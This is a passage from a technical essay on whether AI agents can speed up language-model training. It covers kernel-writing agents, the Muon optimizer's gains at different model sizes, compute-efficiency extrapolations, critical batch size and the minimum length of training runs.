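A contest over one kernel, TriMul, shows this division in more detail. TriMul is part of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, and it combines many small operations with one large matrix multiplication. TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), keeps training its language model while the model works on the problem, so later attempts can benefit from earlier ones. The kernel it wrote merges most of the small operations but leaves the large multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library.

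TTT-Discover's kernel has a "moderate advantage" over the best human entry, probably because it merges more steps at the end of the calculation. The human kernel uses a similar method at the beginning. *K-Search* (2026) reports H100 times of 1,161 microseconds for TTT-Discover's kernel and 1,030 for its own, a reduction of 11%.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reports a TriMul kernel found with a small language model that took 1,111 microseconds during the search. It then averaged 1,129 microseconds over three controlled runs, so the first figure was probably a lucky timing. This kernel, too, calls cuBLAS for the matrix multiplication at many input sizes.

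This matters for training large language models because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's engineers have already tuned well. Agents can gain more speed in the surrounding operations, or when a new model design needs a kernel that nobody has written.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up a complete program that trains a small language model using only CPUs. Favaro and Clark report that the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists this kind of task as "LLM training", separately from tests on kernels and on writing a compiler.

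The improvement from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup shows that the models became much better at this task. To reach 52-fold, a model has to improve almost everything in the program. By Amdahl's law, leaving a part that took 2% of the original running time unchanged would limit the speedup to 50-fold.

But the size of the speedup shows how slow the original program was. If both versions did the same amount of arithmetic, the original ran at no more than 1/52, or about 2%, of the hardware's peak rate. Karpathy's starting run for the speedrun used its chips much better, so doing the same arithmetic faster could have made it at most 2.9 times as fast. A 52-fold speedup of production code would have to come mainly from doing less arithmetic, which usually changes how the model learns and takes full training runs to test.

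Training on CPUs also avoids much of what makes large runs difficult, such as keeping thousands of GPUs busy while they exchange gradients. A program for training a small model on CPUs can show that Claude is good at finding waste, but not that it can solve these problems.

The gains that companies report depend heavily on the starting code:

| Code | Starting point | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
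| Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel | A rule written by experts | 23% |
| FlashAttention kernel | Code already optimized by a compiler | 32% |
| Klarna's training program | One of the company's largest training pipelines | 2-fold |
| Anthropic's test program | Code that a person can make four times as fast within a day | 52-fold |

These results come from different AI systems, so the starting code explains only part of the difference. A stronger model than the ones AlphaEvolve used in 2025 might improve Gemini's kernels further.

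Claude's 52-fold speedup is 13 times the human figure, which is for a few hours of work. A person with a week would presumably get further, but Claude can still save a researcher that week.

These skills may help most with experiments on unusual model designs. Lin and colleagues point out that new designs bring new operations, which need their own kernels to run fast. A researcher who tries such a design often starts with slow code. Suppose an experiment takes ten days because its code runs at a fifth of the speed it could reach. If an agent spends one day writing a kernel that reaches full speed, the researcher has the result after three days instead of ten. The agent would save very little time if specialists had already spent months tuning the code.

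## Whether speed-ups found on small models work on large ones

Volunteers and AI agents look for speed-ups on small models because the experiments are short and cheap. A laboratory benefits only if the speed-ups also work on models that take thousands or millions of times as much compute to train.

To compare two training methods at a given size, researchers can ask how much less compute the new one needs to match the old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this as a function. If the old method reaches some loss with C FLOPs and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). Here are three ways a gain can depend on compute, with invented numbers:

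| Kind of gain | At 10^18 FLOPs | At 10^21 FLOPs | At 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Growing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Local | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Karpathy's starting run for the speedrun took about 7 × 10^18 FLOPs, so the contest is run at a scale close to that of the left-hand column. At that scale, contestants can't tell a constant gain from a local one, and they would reject the growing gain because it makes the small model slower to train.

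Growing gains occur when the loss falls more steeply with compute under the new method. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a × C^(−α) with the old method and b × C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant if α and β are equal, and grows without limit if β is larger. In the table, α/β is 0.9, so every thousandfold increase in compute doubles the gain.

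Speed-ups that don't work on larger models often come from settings such as the learning rate, whose best value changes with model size. A contestant who finds a better learning rate for a model with 124 million parameters has learned little about the best one for a model with 100 billion.

### What Moonshot AI changed in Muon

Muon, the optimizer that evens out each update to a weight matrix, is the speedrun invention with the best record on large models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its first results with Muon in February 2025, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025), which describes two changes to the speedrun's version.

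They added weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step so that weights don't keep growing over a long run. AdamW already used weight decay.

They also rescaled the updates. Muon brings all singular values of an update close to 1. The squared entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared singular values, so for an n × m matrix they add up to about the smaller of n and m. Spread over n × m entries, this gives a typical entry of 1/√max(n, m). In a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, each weight moves by about 1/32 of the learning rate, but in one with 16,384 it moves by only 1/128. Multiplying by √max(n, m) removes this difference. Moonshot AI then multiplied by 0.2, which *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives as the typical size of an AdamW update. *MeqMuon* (2026) writes out the full rule, which amounts to:

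W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η × 0.2 × √max(n, m) × O

Here W is the weight matrix, O is the evened-out update, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The updates are now about as large as AdamW's, so a team that switches to Muon can keep the learning rate it has already tuned.

With these changes, Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed 51.9% as many FLOPs as AdamW to reach the same loss, a gain of about 1.9 times. They tested this on fairly small models, with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and so uses about 3 billion parameters. Training Moonlight took roughly 10^23 FLOPs, more than 10,000 times as many as Karpathy's run. Moonlight shows that Muon works at that size,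 but Liu and colleagues measured the roughly twofold saving on the smaller models.

Moonshot AI added a form of clipping called QK-Clip to Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Attention scores can grow out of control and make training unstable, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) names QK-Clip as one way to prevent this. The speedrun's QK-norm serves the same purpose.

### Which large models use Muon

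METR notes that GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also used Muon. DeepSeek adopted it in 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites faster learning and better stability as reasons. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of the model but keeps AdamW for the token embeddings, the output head and some smaller parts. Its model normalizes queries and keys, so it does not need QK-Clip.

DeepSeek changed Muon again for its next model. In attention, one large matrix holds the query weights of all the heads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that splitting this matrix by head and evening out each part separately worked better than evening out the whole matrix at once. It adds that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same advantage.

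Several competing companies have adopted Muon, which is good evidence that it is useful on large models. But this doesn't show how much compute Muon saves on them, since a company that trains a model once with Muon has no matching AdamW run to compare it with.

Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers on two fairly large mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. On the smaller model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size, with fewer sudden jumps. The version trained with Muon scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 54.5 for the AdamW version, but their average coding scores were the same.

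On the larger model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large, about 50 million tokens instead of 25 million. Its coding average was higher (63.5 against 59.0), but its mathematics average was lower (80.8 against 84.0). Training on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 steps at the smaller batch size and 20,000 at the larger. Khona and colleagues started with smaller batches and increased them, so the real saving in steps was a little smaller. Even so, a laboratory with enough chips could use Muon to finish a run considerably sooner without reducing the amount of computation.

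They did not convert the lower loss into a saving in compute, so their results show that an advantage survives but not whether it is as large as on small models. They also dropped or changed some of Muon's details. Nesterov momentum, which the speedrun uses, didn't help them, and they ran the evening-out rule for 16 rounds instead of five.

SOAP, the relative of Muon that appears in the agents' best recipes on the optimizer track, did much worse at first. SOAP works out which directions in a weight matrix to treat separately, and the standard program updates these directions only about every ten steps. On a model with 621 million parameters, this made the loss jump early on, but training recovered, so someone who had tested only that model could have dismissed the jumps as harmless. On a model with 8 billion parameters, training broke down and the result was worse than with AdamW. Khona and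 colleagues fixed this by updating the directions at every step and including the newest gradient. SOAP then did slightly better than Muon.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, doubted claims that many new optimizers train models twice as fast as AdamW. They suspected that researchers had tuned their own methods more carefully than the AdamW runs used for comparison. In one widely copied AdamW recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

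They therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers in the same way. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept every change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of training text, then used the results to predict the best settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

Muon and similar optimizers needed fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, but the difference was smaller than their developers had claimed. AdamW needed 1.3 to 1.4 times as many tokens at 0.1 billion parameters, about 1.3 times as many at 0.5 billion and only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the advantage no longer led to better results on other tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion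 parameters.

If this is right, Muon's gain is mostly limited to small models. But at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues used predicted settings, and they describe fully checking the prediction only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, Muon's advantage would appear to shrink with model size even if it didn't.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that such errors explain the conflicting results. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used mathematical rules to choose the settings for larger models. For Muon, the learning rate should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of a matrix's output width to its input width, so it stays the same if both widths grow by the same factor. Weight decay should be inversely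 proportional to the width.

With these rules, Muon was about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers instead scaled both of Muon's settings in the way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. They also think Moonshot AI's method of matching the size of AdamW's updates is incorrect.

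This dispute depends on very small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that a language model's loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed. At that rate, a difference of about 1% in loss separates a speed-up of 1.1 times from one of 1.4 times. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily raise the loss by that much.

Batch size also affects the comparison, because Muon does relatively better with larger batches. According to Wen and colleagues, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that two relatives of AdamW beat Muon. They think this is mainly because the paper's most thorough experiments used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while their own used at least 0.4 million. Khona and colleagues used batches of 25 million tokens or more, which may be why Muon still beat AdamW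 in their runs, at model sizes where Wen and colleagues' curve predicts it would fall behind.

| Source | Model size (billions of parameters) | Muon compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 | About 1.9 times as efficient |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1–1.2 | 1.4 times as efficient, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 | About 1.4 times as efficient at every size |
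| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1–4 | Lower loss after any number of steps |
| Khona and colleagues | 30 and 72, mixture-of-experts | Lower loss |

Muon's gain is probably roughly constant across model sizes, and closer to 1.4 than to 2, provided that the developer adjusts its settings correctly for each size. Nobody has measured the gain for the largest models. Finding the right settings takes work, because researchers can't practically try dozens of them on a model that takes weeks to train.

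### Gains that grow with compute

Muon fits the idea that algorithms improve through many separate steps, each saving a fixed share of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea on the history of language models. An earlier estimate, based on published results, was that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced that gain.

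They ran ablation experiments, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a method and measures how much worse the method performs. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way it represents positions, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer itself, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement. Some of them evidently fix the same weakness, so each adds less when another is already in place.

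To check whether any gains grow with model size, the researchers trained models of several sizes and compared how steeply the loss fell. The slope was almost the same for a modern Transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017, so the gain from those improvements stays constant as models grow. The gain from using Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, instead of a much simpler optimizer was also constant.

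The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps what it remembers in a fixed-size summary. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain.

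The gain from better balancing model size and training text also grows with compute. Developers once used most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that the amount of text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The two rules give similar results for small compute budgets but increasingly different ones for larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget.

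All the constant gains together multiply efficiency by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. That is 11.7 doublings, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 10.3 of them, or 88%.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the speedrun's starting model, and the final budget is more than 100,000 times what such a model needs. A small error in either slope would greatly change the 352-fold figure. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the slopes by 25%. They had only rough estimates, taken from other papers, of the gains from better data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts models.

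### Why a small contest misses growing gains

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 FLOPs, close to the compute of Karpathy's starting run. A speedrun contestant would have noticed that the Transformer is better, but not that its gain reaches several hundredfold at larger budgets. A change whose gain starts below 1, like the growing gain in the table of invented numbers, would never have set a record. Gundlach and colleagues think such changes may exist, and that researchers without much compute could not recognize them.

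The contest's runs have also become less like the training of large models. Because the target loss is fixed and nearly all of the speed-up comes from doing fewer FLOPs, a record run in 2026 used roughly a thirtieth of the compute of Karpathy's run. Contestants now pick the methods that work best in very short runs. Several newer optimizers failed for the Yale students because they needed more steps than the whole run had, which is weak evidence of how they would do in a run of 40,000 steps.

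Testing a change at several model sizes would show how the speed-up varies with size, but the largest test accounts for most of the cost. If a researcher repeats a $10 experiment with ten times and a hundred times the compute, the three runs cost $1,110 in total, of which $1,000 is for the largest.

Whether speed-ups carry over to large models affects whether the loop could run on a fixed number of chips. Davidson's reply to the compute objection depends on researchers learning what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. They can do this if gains stay constant as models grow, and an AI system could then test thousands of ideas with little compute. If the important gains grow with compute, small tests will give the wrong ranking of ideas, and research will depend on large experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-size version.

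Because some gains grow with scale, past progress is also a poor guide to how fast methods would improve without more chips. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything. The developer's methods seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the training budget. They show no improvement against an ordinary Transformer, since they are always twice as efficient. The apparent progress would stop if the budget stopped growing.

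### The speedrun on larger models

The contest's medium track is a direct but modest test. Its starting model has nearly three times as many parameters as the main track's. Most of the medium track's progress came from adopting the main track's changes, essentially in one step, and the total gains on the two tracks look similar. Loss curves in the contest's code repository extend the comparison to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times as many as the main track's starting model. The gains are again similar, but slightly larger on the smaller model.

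So most of the speedrun's progress, like the changes that Karpathy's agent found for nanochat, works at more than one model size. But contestants carried the changes over together, and the combination can work well even if some of the changes no longer help. Finding out which ones still do would require ablations at the larger size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the tricks will not scale. Finely tuned schedules and settings are the most likely to fail. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is also still tiny compared with Kimi K2.

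Some ideas have moved from large models to the speedrun instead. Engram, the DeepSeek design behind Bigram Hash Embedding, is now part of V4.1-Flash, which suggests that such lookup tables are useful in large models too.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion, particularly if the larger model has a different architecture. The recent large models named above are all mixture-of-experts models, while the speedrun's model uses all its layers for every token.

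This difference affects how many tokens each part of the model learns from. If a model sends each token to k of its N experts, and the tokens spread out evenly, each expert processes a fraction k/N of the batch. The larger of Nvidia's two models uses 6 of 512 experts, so each expert gets about 295,000 tokens from a batch of 25 million. That is only slightly more than the speedrun's entire batch in autumn 2025. The attention layers process all 25 million. Small experiments may therefore be a fair guide to how the experts learn, but a poor guide to how the rest of the model does.

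Mixture-of-experts models also have problems that the speedrun cannot show. In these models, a router decides which experts each token goes to. If it sends most tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) found that Muon makes this problem worse in the first mixture-of-experts layer. *EnergyCal* (2026) addresses sudden jumps in the loss when developers use optimizers like Muon on models with many experts.

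Still, Muon's advantage does not seem to depend on the speedrun's architecture. In *LoopTitan* (2026), every mixture-of-experts model trained with both optimizers reached a lower loss with Muon. The final loss with Muon also varied about half as much between repeated runs. If that holds elsewhere, researchers would need only about a quarter as many repeats to detect a difference of a given size, a saving in compute that speedrun times do not measure. Most of the speedrun's other inventions, such as Paired Head Attention and Backout, have had no comparable public test on large mixture-of-experts models.

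Even less is known about later stages of training. The speedrun measures only how well a model predicts text. After a model learns to do that, developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which it tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. Muon's advantage can disappear in these later stages. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that when Moonshot AI used Muon to train an existing public model on example answers, it did only as well as AdamW. One possible cause is the switch from one optimizer to another between stages. *EnergyCal* cites a 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues on Muon's failures in reinforcement learning and ways to fix them.

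Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments, but they cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The NanoGPT speedrun can't measure such a gain because it only times how long a model takes to train to a loss of 3.28.

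## Why the largest training runs stay long

A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its training code can train the same model in 45 days instead of 90, but developers have mostly used such gains to train better models. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training runs became about 1.4 times as long every year. It also found that training runs for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010 grew more slowly, becoming about 1.2 times as long every year.

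Large training runs became longer even though software improved, so their length is partly a choice. But the steps in a run have to happen one after another, which sets a minimum length.

### The best length for a run

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) ask when a developer with a fixed budget should start a run that has to end by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later lets the developer use better chips and algorithms.

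Suppose that these improvements make each dollar buy more effective compute per day, at a continuous growth rate g. A run that starts at time s and ends at time T then gets an amount of effective compute proportional to:

e^(gs) × (T − s)

The derivative with respect to s is e^(gs) × (g(T − s) − 1), which is zero when T − s = 1/g. The best run length is therefore 1/g, or about 1.44 times the doubling time of efficiency.

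In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the doubling time for hardware at 2.46 years, so the best length for a training run with hardware progress alone was 3.6 years. Adding software progress reduced it to 1.2 years. If budgets also grew and the developer could not add chips during a run, the best length fell to 6.5 months.

Epoch AI later repeated the calculation, assuming faster software progress of threefold a year and hardware progress of 1.35-fold a year, and found that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If the existing trend continued, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

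This argument answers the claim that large runs will always take months. Here is what the formula gives for other rates of software progress, with hardware still improving 1.35-fold a year:

| Software progress per year | Best length of a run |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 15.6 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months |
| 100-fold | 2.4 months |
| 4,096-fold (doubling every month) | 1.4 months |

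The last row is close to the starting pace in Davidson's spreadsheet models. With no new chips, the best run length would be about 44 days, less than half the length of his initial 100-day run. Developers in such a race would shorten their runs out of self-interest, because a long run would tie up their chips with an outdated recipe.

The formula assumes that progress is steady and that the developer cannot improve the recipe during the run. It also depends on the rate of software progress, which researchers dispute, as the first two rows show. Sevilla and colleagues regard their results as upper limits, because technical failures and uncertainty about future progress both favor shorter runs. For example, Meta's engineers reported that hardware failures forced them to step in at least every day or two while training their OPT model.

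A developer also loses little by choosing a run much shorter than the best length. By the same formula, a run half as long as the best one gets 82% as much effective compute by the deadline, because it starts later with a better recipe. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run still gets about two thirds of the maximum. A laboratory that wants results sooner can therefore get them by giving up a moderate amount of effective compute.

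Laboratories that rent chips have a reason to shorten their training runs further, because they can wait for better algorithms and then train briefly on many more chips while paying for the same number of chip-hours. How much they can shorten a run depends on how well training divides among chips.

### When extra chips stop helping

Larger batches make the gradient less noisy, but each further increase helps less. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculate how much a single step can lower the loss with a batch of size B:

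progress = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise is the noise scale, roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Doubling the batch raises progress from 9% to 17% of the maximum if the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, but only from 91% to 95% if it is ten times the noise scale.

For a whole run, this leads to a relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

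(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and E_min is the number of examples needed when the developer uses data as economically as possible. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E = B × S, the relation can be rewritten as:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

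Take an invented run that needs at least 200,000 steps and at least 8 trillion tokens, so its critical batch size is 40 million tokens. Each chip processes 1,000 tokens per step, and a step takes 8.64 seconds, which makes 10,000 steps a day. The developer adds chips by enlarging the batch:

| Chips | Batch (million tokens) | Steps | Days | Tokens processed (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 |
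| 20,000 | 20 | 600,000 | 60 | 12 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 40 | 16 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 300,000 | 30 | 24 |
| 160,000 | 160 | 250,000 | 25 | 40 |
| 320,000 | 320 | 225,000 | 22.5 | 72 |

The first doubling of the number of chips saves 40 days and adds 20% to the compute, while the last saves only two and a half days and adds 80%. Larger batches alone cannot bring this run below 20 days, however many chips the developer buys.

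### How large useful batches get

The formula describes a whole run with a single critical batch size, but that size changes as the model learns. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at several points in the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From each saved copy of a model, they started several short runs of 2 billion tokens each, with different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that did not noticeably raise the loss.

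The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. The noise scale takes less compute to measure, but it underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. It therefore explains why useful batch size has a limit but is a poor way to estimate that limit.

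Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice. The run took 43% fewer steps than the original and ended with a slightly lower loss. This change of schedule would save a developer with enough chips a lot of waiting time.

Developers of large models already increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 started with batches of 4 million tokens, then moved to 8 million and 16 million, and MiniMax-01's batch size doubled three times, from 16 million to 128 million. The developers chose both schedules by hand.

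Longer training allows larger batches. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying model size and the amount of text separately. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and barely depended on model size. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same relation with a different training setup and a different definition of critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than with small batches, while Bergsma and colleagues follow McCandlish's definition, the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum amount of data.

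If the useful batch size grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so does the number of steps. A run on 100 times as many tokens then needs only ten times as many steps. The same relation may also limit how much better software reduces the number of steps. If a new method needed a quarter of the tokens and the relation still held, the useful batch size would halve, and the minimum number of steps would fall by half instead of three quarters. Nobody has established that the relation holds from one training method to another, and Muon's good results with very large batches suggest that the optimizer can change it.

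The formula also fails for very small batches. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that it makes a batch of one the most economical, whereas with AdamW the best batch grows with the amount of text. He proposes a formula with separate terms for model size N, batch size M and number of steps K:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

In this formula, E, A, B, C and the exponents are constants. An unlimited batch size removes the third term but leaves the fourth, so reaching a given loss still takes a minimum number of steps. The limit on how much extra chips can shorten training therefore doesn't depend on McCandlish's exact formula.

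Bergsma and colleagues also found that developers may be able to finish training sooner by using more total compute. To do this, they train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal. Each step then takes less arithmetic, and the extra text allows larger batches.

### The shortest possible step

Developers can also use extra chips to shorten each step. In the example above, each chip processed its own share of the text, which is called data parallelism. Developers can divide the model itself too. In pipeline parallelism each chip handles some of the layers, and in tensor parallelism several chips share each matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites Falcon-180B, whose developers combined 64-way data parallelism with 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

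The more chips share a multiplication, the less arithmetic each one does before it has to exchange results with the others. Each exchange takes some minimum time, the latency, however little data the chips send. Epoch AI assumes two exchanges per layer, once on the way forward through the model and once on the way back when the chips compute the gradient:

shortest step = 4 × number of layers × latency

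With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, each step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a run of a million steps would take at least about 72 minutes.

Larger models usually need more steps, so a deadline limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 2 × 10^31 FLOPs for a three-month run, with batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens of text per parameter. If the batches and number of layers stay the same, the limit falls with the square of the time allowed, because half the time allows half as much text and therefore half as many parameters. A nine-day run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOPs, and a run of about a day 2 × 10^27, which is still 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run at the time of its analysis.

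Finishing 2 × 10^27 FLOPs in a day would take nearly 60 million H100s at 40% utilization, and utilization would be far lower with the work spread across so many chips. At present, developers run out of chips, or money for them, long before latency limits how fast they can train. The largest runs take months mainly because developers choose to do more arithmetic than their chips can finish quickly.

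Utilization becomes a problem at a much smaller scale than latency does. Epoch AI estimates that three-month runs become inefficient above about 2 × 10^28 FLOPs, because chips then spend more time moving data than calculating. The estimate depends heavily on batch size, and the threshold rises to about 3 × 10^30 FLOPs if batches can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found.

Software can shorten a run in several ways, each with its own limit:

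| What makes the run long | What software can change | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens needed | Better optimizers, model designs and choice of text | An unknown minimum |
| Number of steps for those tokens | Larger batches, introduced gradually | Critical batch size |
| Time per step | Less arithmetic, faster kernels, communication during calculation, fewer layers | Latency |

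In the invented run, a step takes 8.64 seconds, 2,000 times Epoch AI's minimum for a model with 120 layers. Software could halve that time almost eleven times before reaching the latency limit. Davidson's idea of halving a 90-day run ten times is therefore compatible with this limit, even if the number of steps stays the same. The halvings would get harder, though, because as the arithmetic per step shrinks on a fixed set of chips, communication takes up a larger share of the time. By Amdahl's law, further savings in arithmetic then shorten the step less. Reducing the number of steps avoids this problem.

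### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

When a model learns to predict text, every batch is ready before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own training data by attempting tasks. Each attempt is called an episode, and the developer usually scores it by checking the result at the end, for instance by running tests on a program the model wrote.

An episode is itself serial, because the model generates its answer one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. The model may also have to wait for a program to compile or an experiment to finish. More chips let a developer run more episodes at once, but do little to shorten a single long one.

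Suppose an episode takes five hours and training needs 200 updates, each based on episodes from the latest version of the model. Training then takes at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, even with unlimited chips. If some episodes take longer than others, each update has to wait for its slowest episode.

Larger batches can reduce the number of updates, but only up to a point. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a common method, GRPO, with eight answers in each group. For batch settings from 64 to 1,024, the model learned about equally well from the same number of answers, so larger batches reduced the number of updates without requiring more answers. This pattern did not hold at 2,048 and 4,096. McCandlish and colleagues found that complex games allow very large batches because success or failure gives a very noisy signal. For an agent that played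 Dota 2, the batches could be over a million time steps. Long tasks may therefore divide well among many chips, but this doesn't shorten the episodes.

Asynchronous training recovers part of the lost time. Some chips keep producing episodes while others update the model, and the developer doesn't wait for every episode to end before the next update. In the example, the developer could start a new group of episodes every hour and update the model whenever a group finishes. The 200 updates would then take a little over 200 hours, or about eight and a half days instead of 42.

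The drawback is that the model learns from outdated behavior. An episode that started five hours ago reflects the model as it was about five updates ago, and may contain mistakes the current version no longer makes. The training method can correct for some of this, but if the versions differ too much, the updates become unreliable. When an update changes how the model approaches a task, the developer still has to wait five hours to see whether the new approach works.

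Software can shorten episodes by generating tokens faster, scoring partial progress, or dividing long tasks into shorter ones. If the task is AI research, software can also shorten the experiments inside the episode. An agent that learns by improving training code gets its score sooner when that code trains a model in one minute instead of 45.

### What only a full-size run can answer

Researchers need a full-size run to find out how good the final model is and whether all the changes work together at that scale. Instabilities may not show up in smaller runs, as happened with SOAP, and smaller runs can be misleading about changes whose benefit grows with compute. Bergsma and colleagues note that developers can't try out different settings in the largest runs. They have to predict the settings from smaller ones.

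Such predictions can work well. Bergsma and colleagues found a rule for weight decay and checked it on models that took 1,000 times as much compute to train as their smallest ones. The critical batch size barely depends on model size, so developers can also estimate it on a small model if they train that model on enough text. With rules like these, developers can run several quick experiments to answer a question that would otherwise need a large run.

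Laboratories already spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share for three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
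| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

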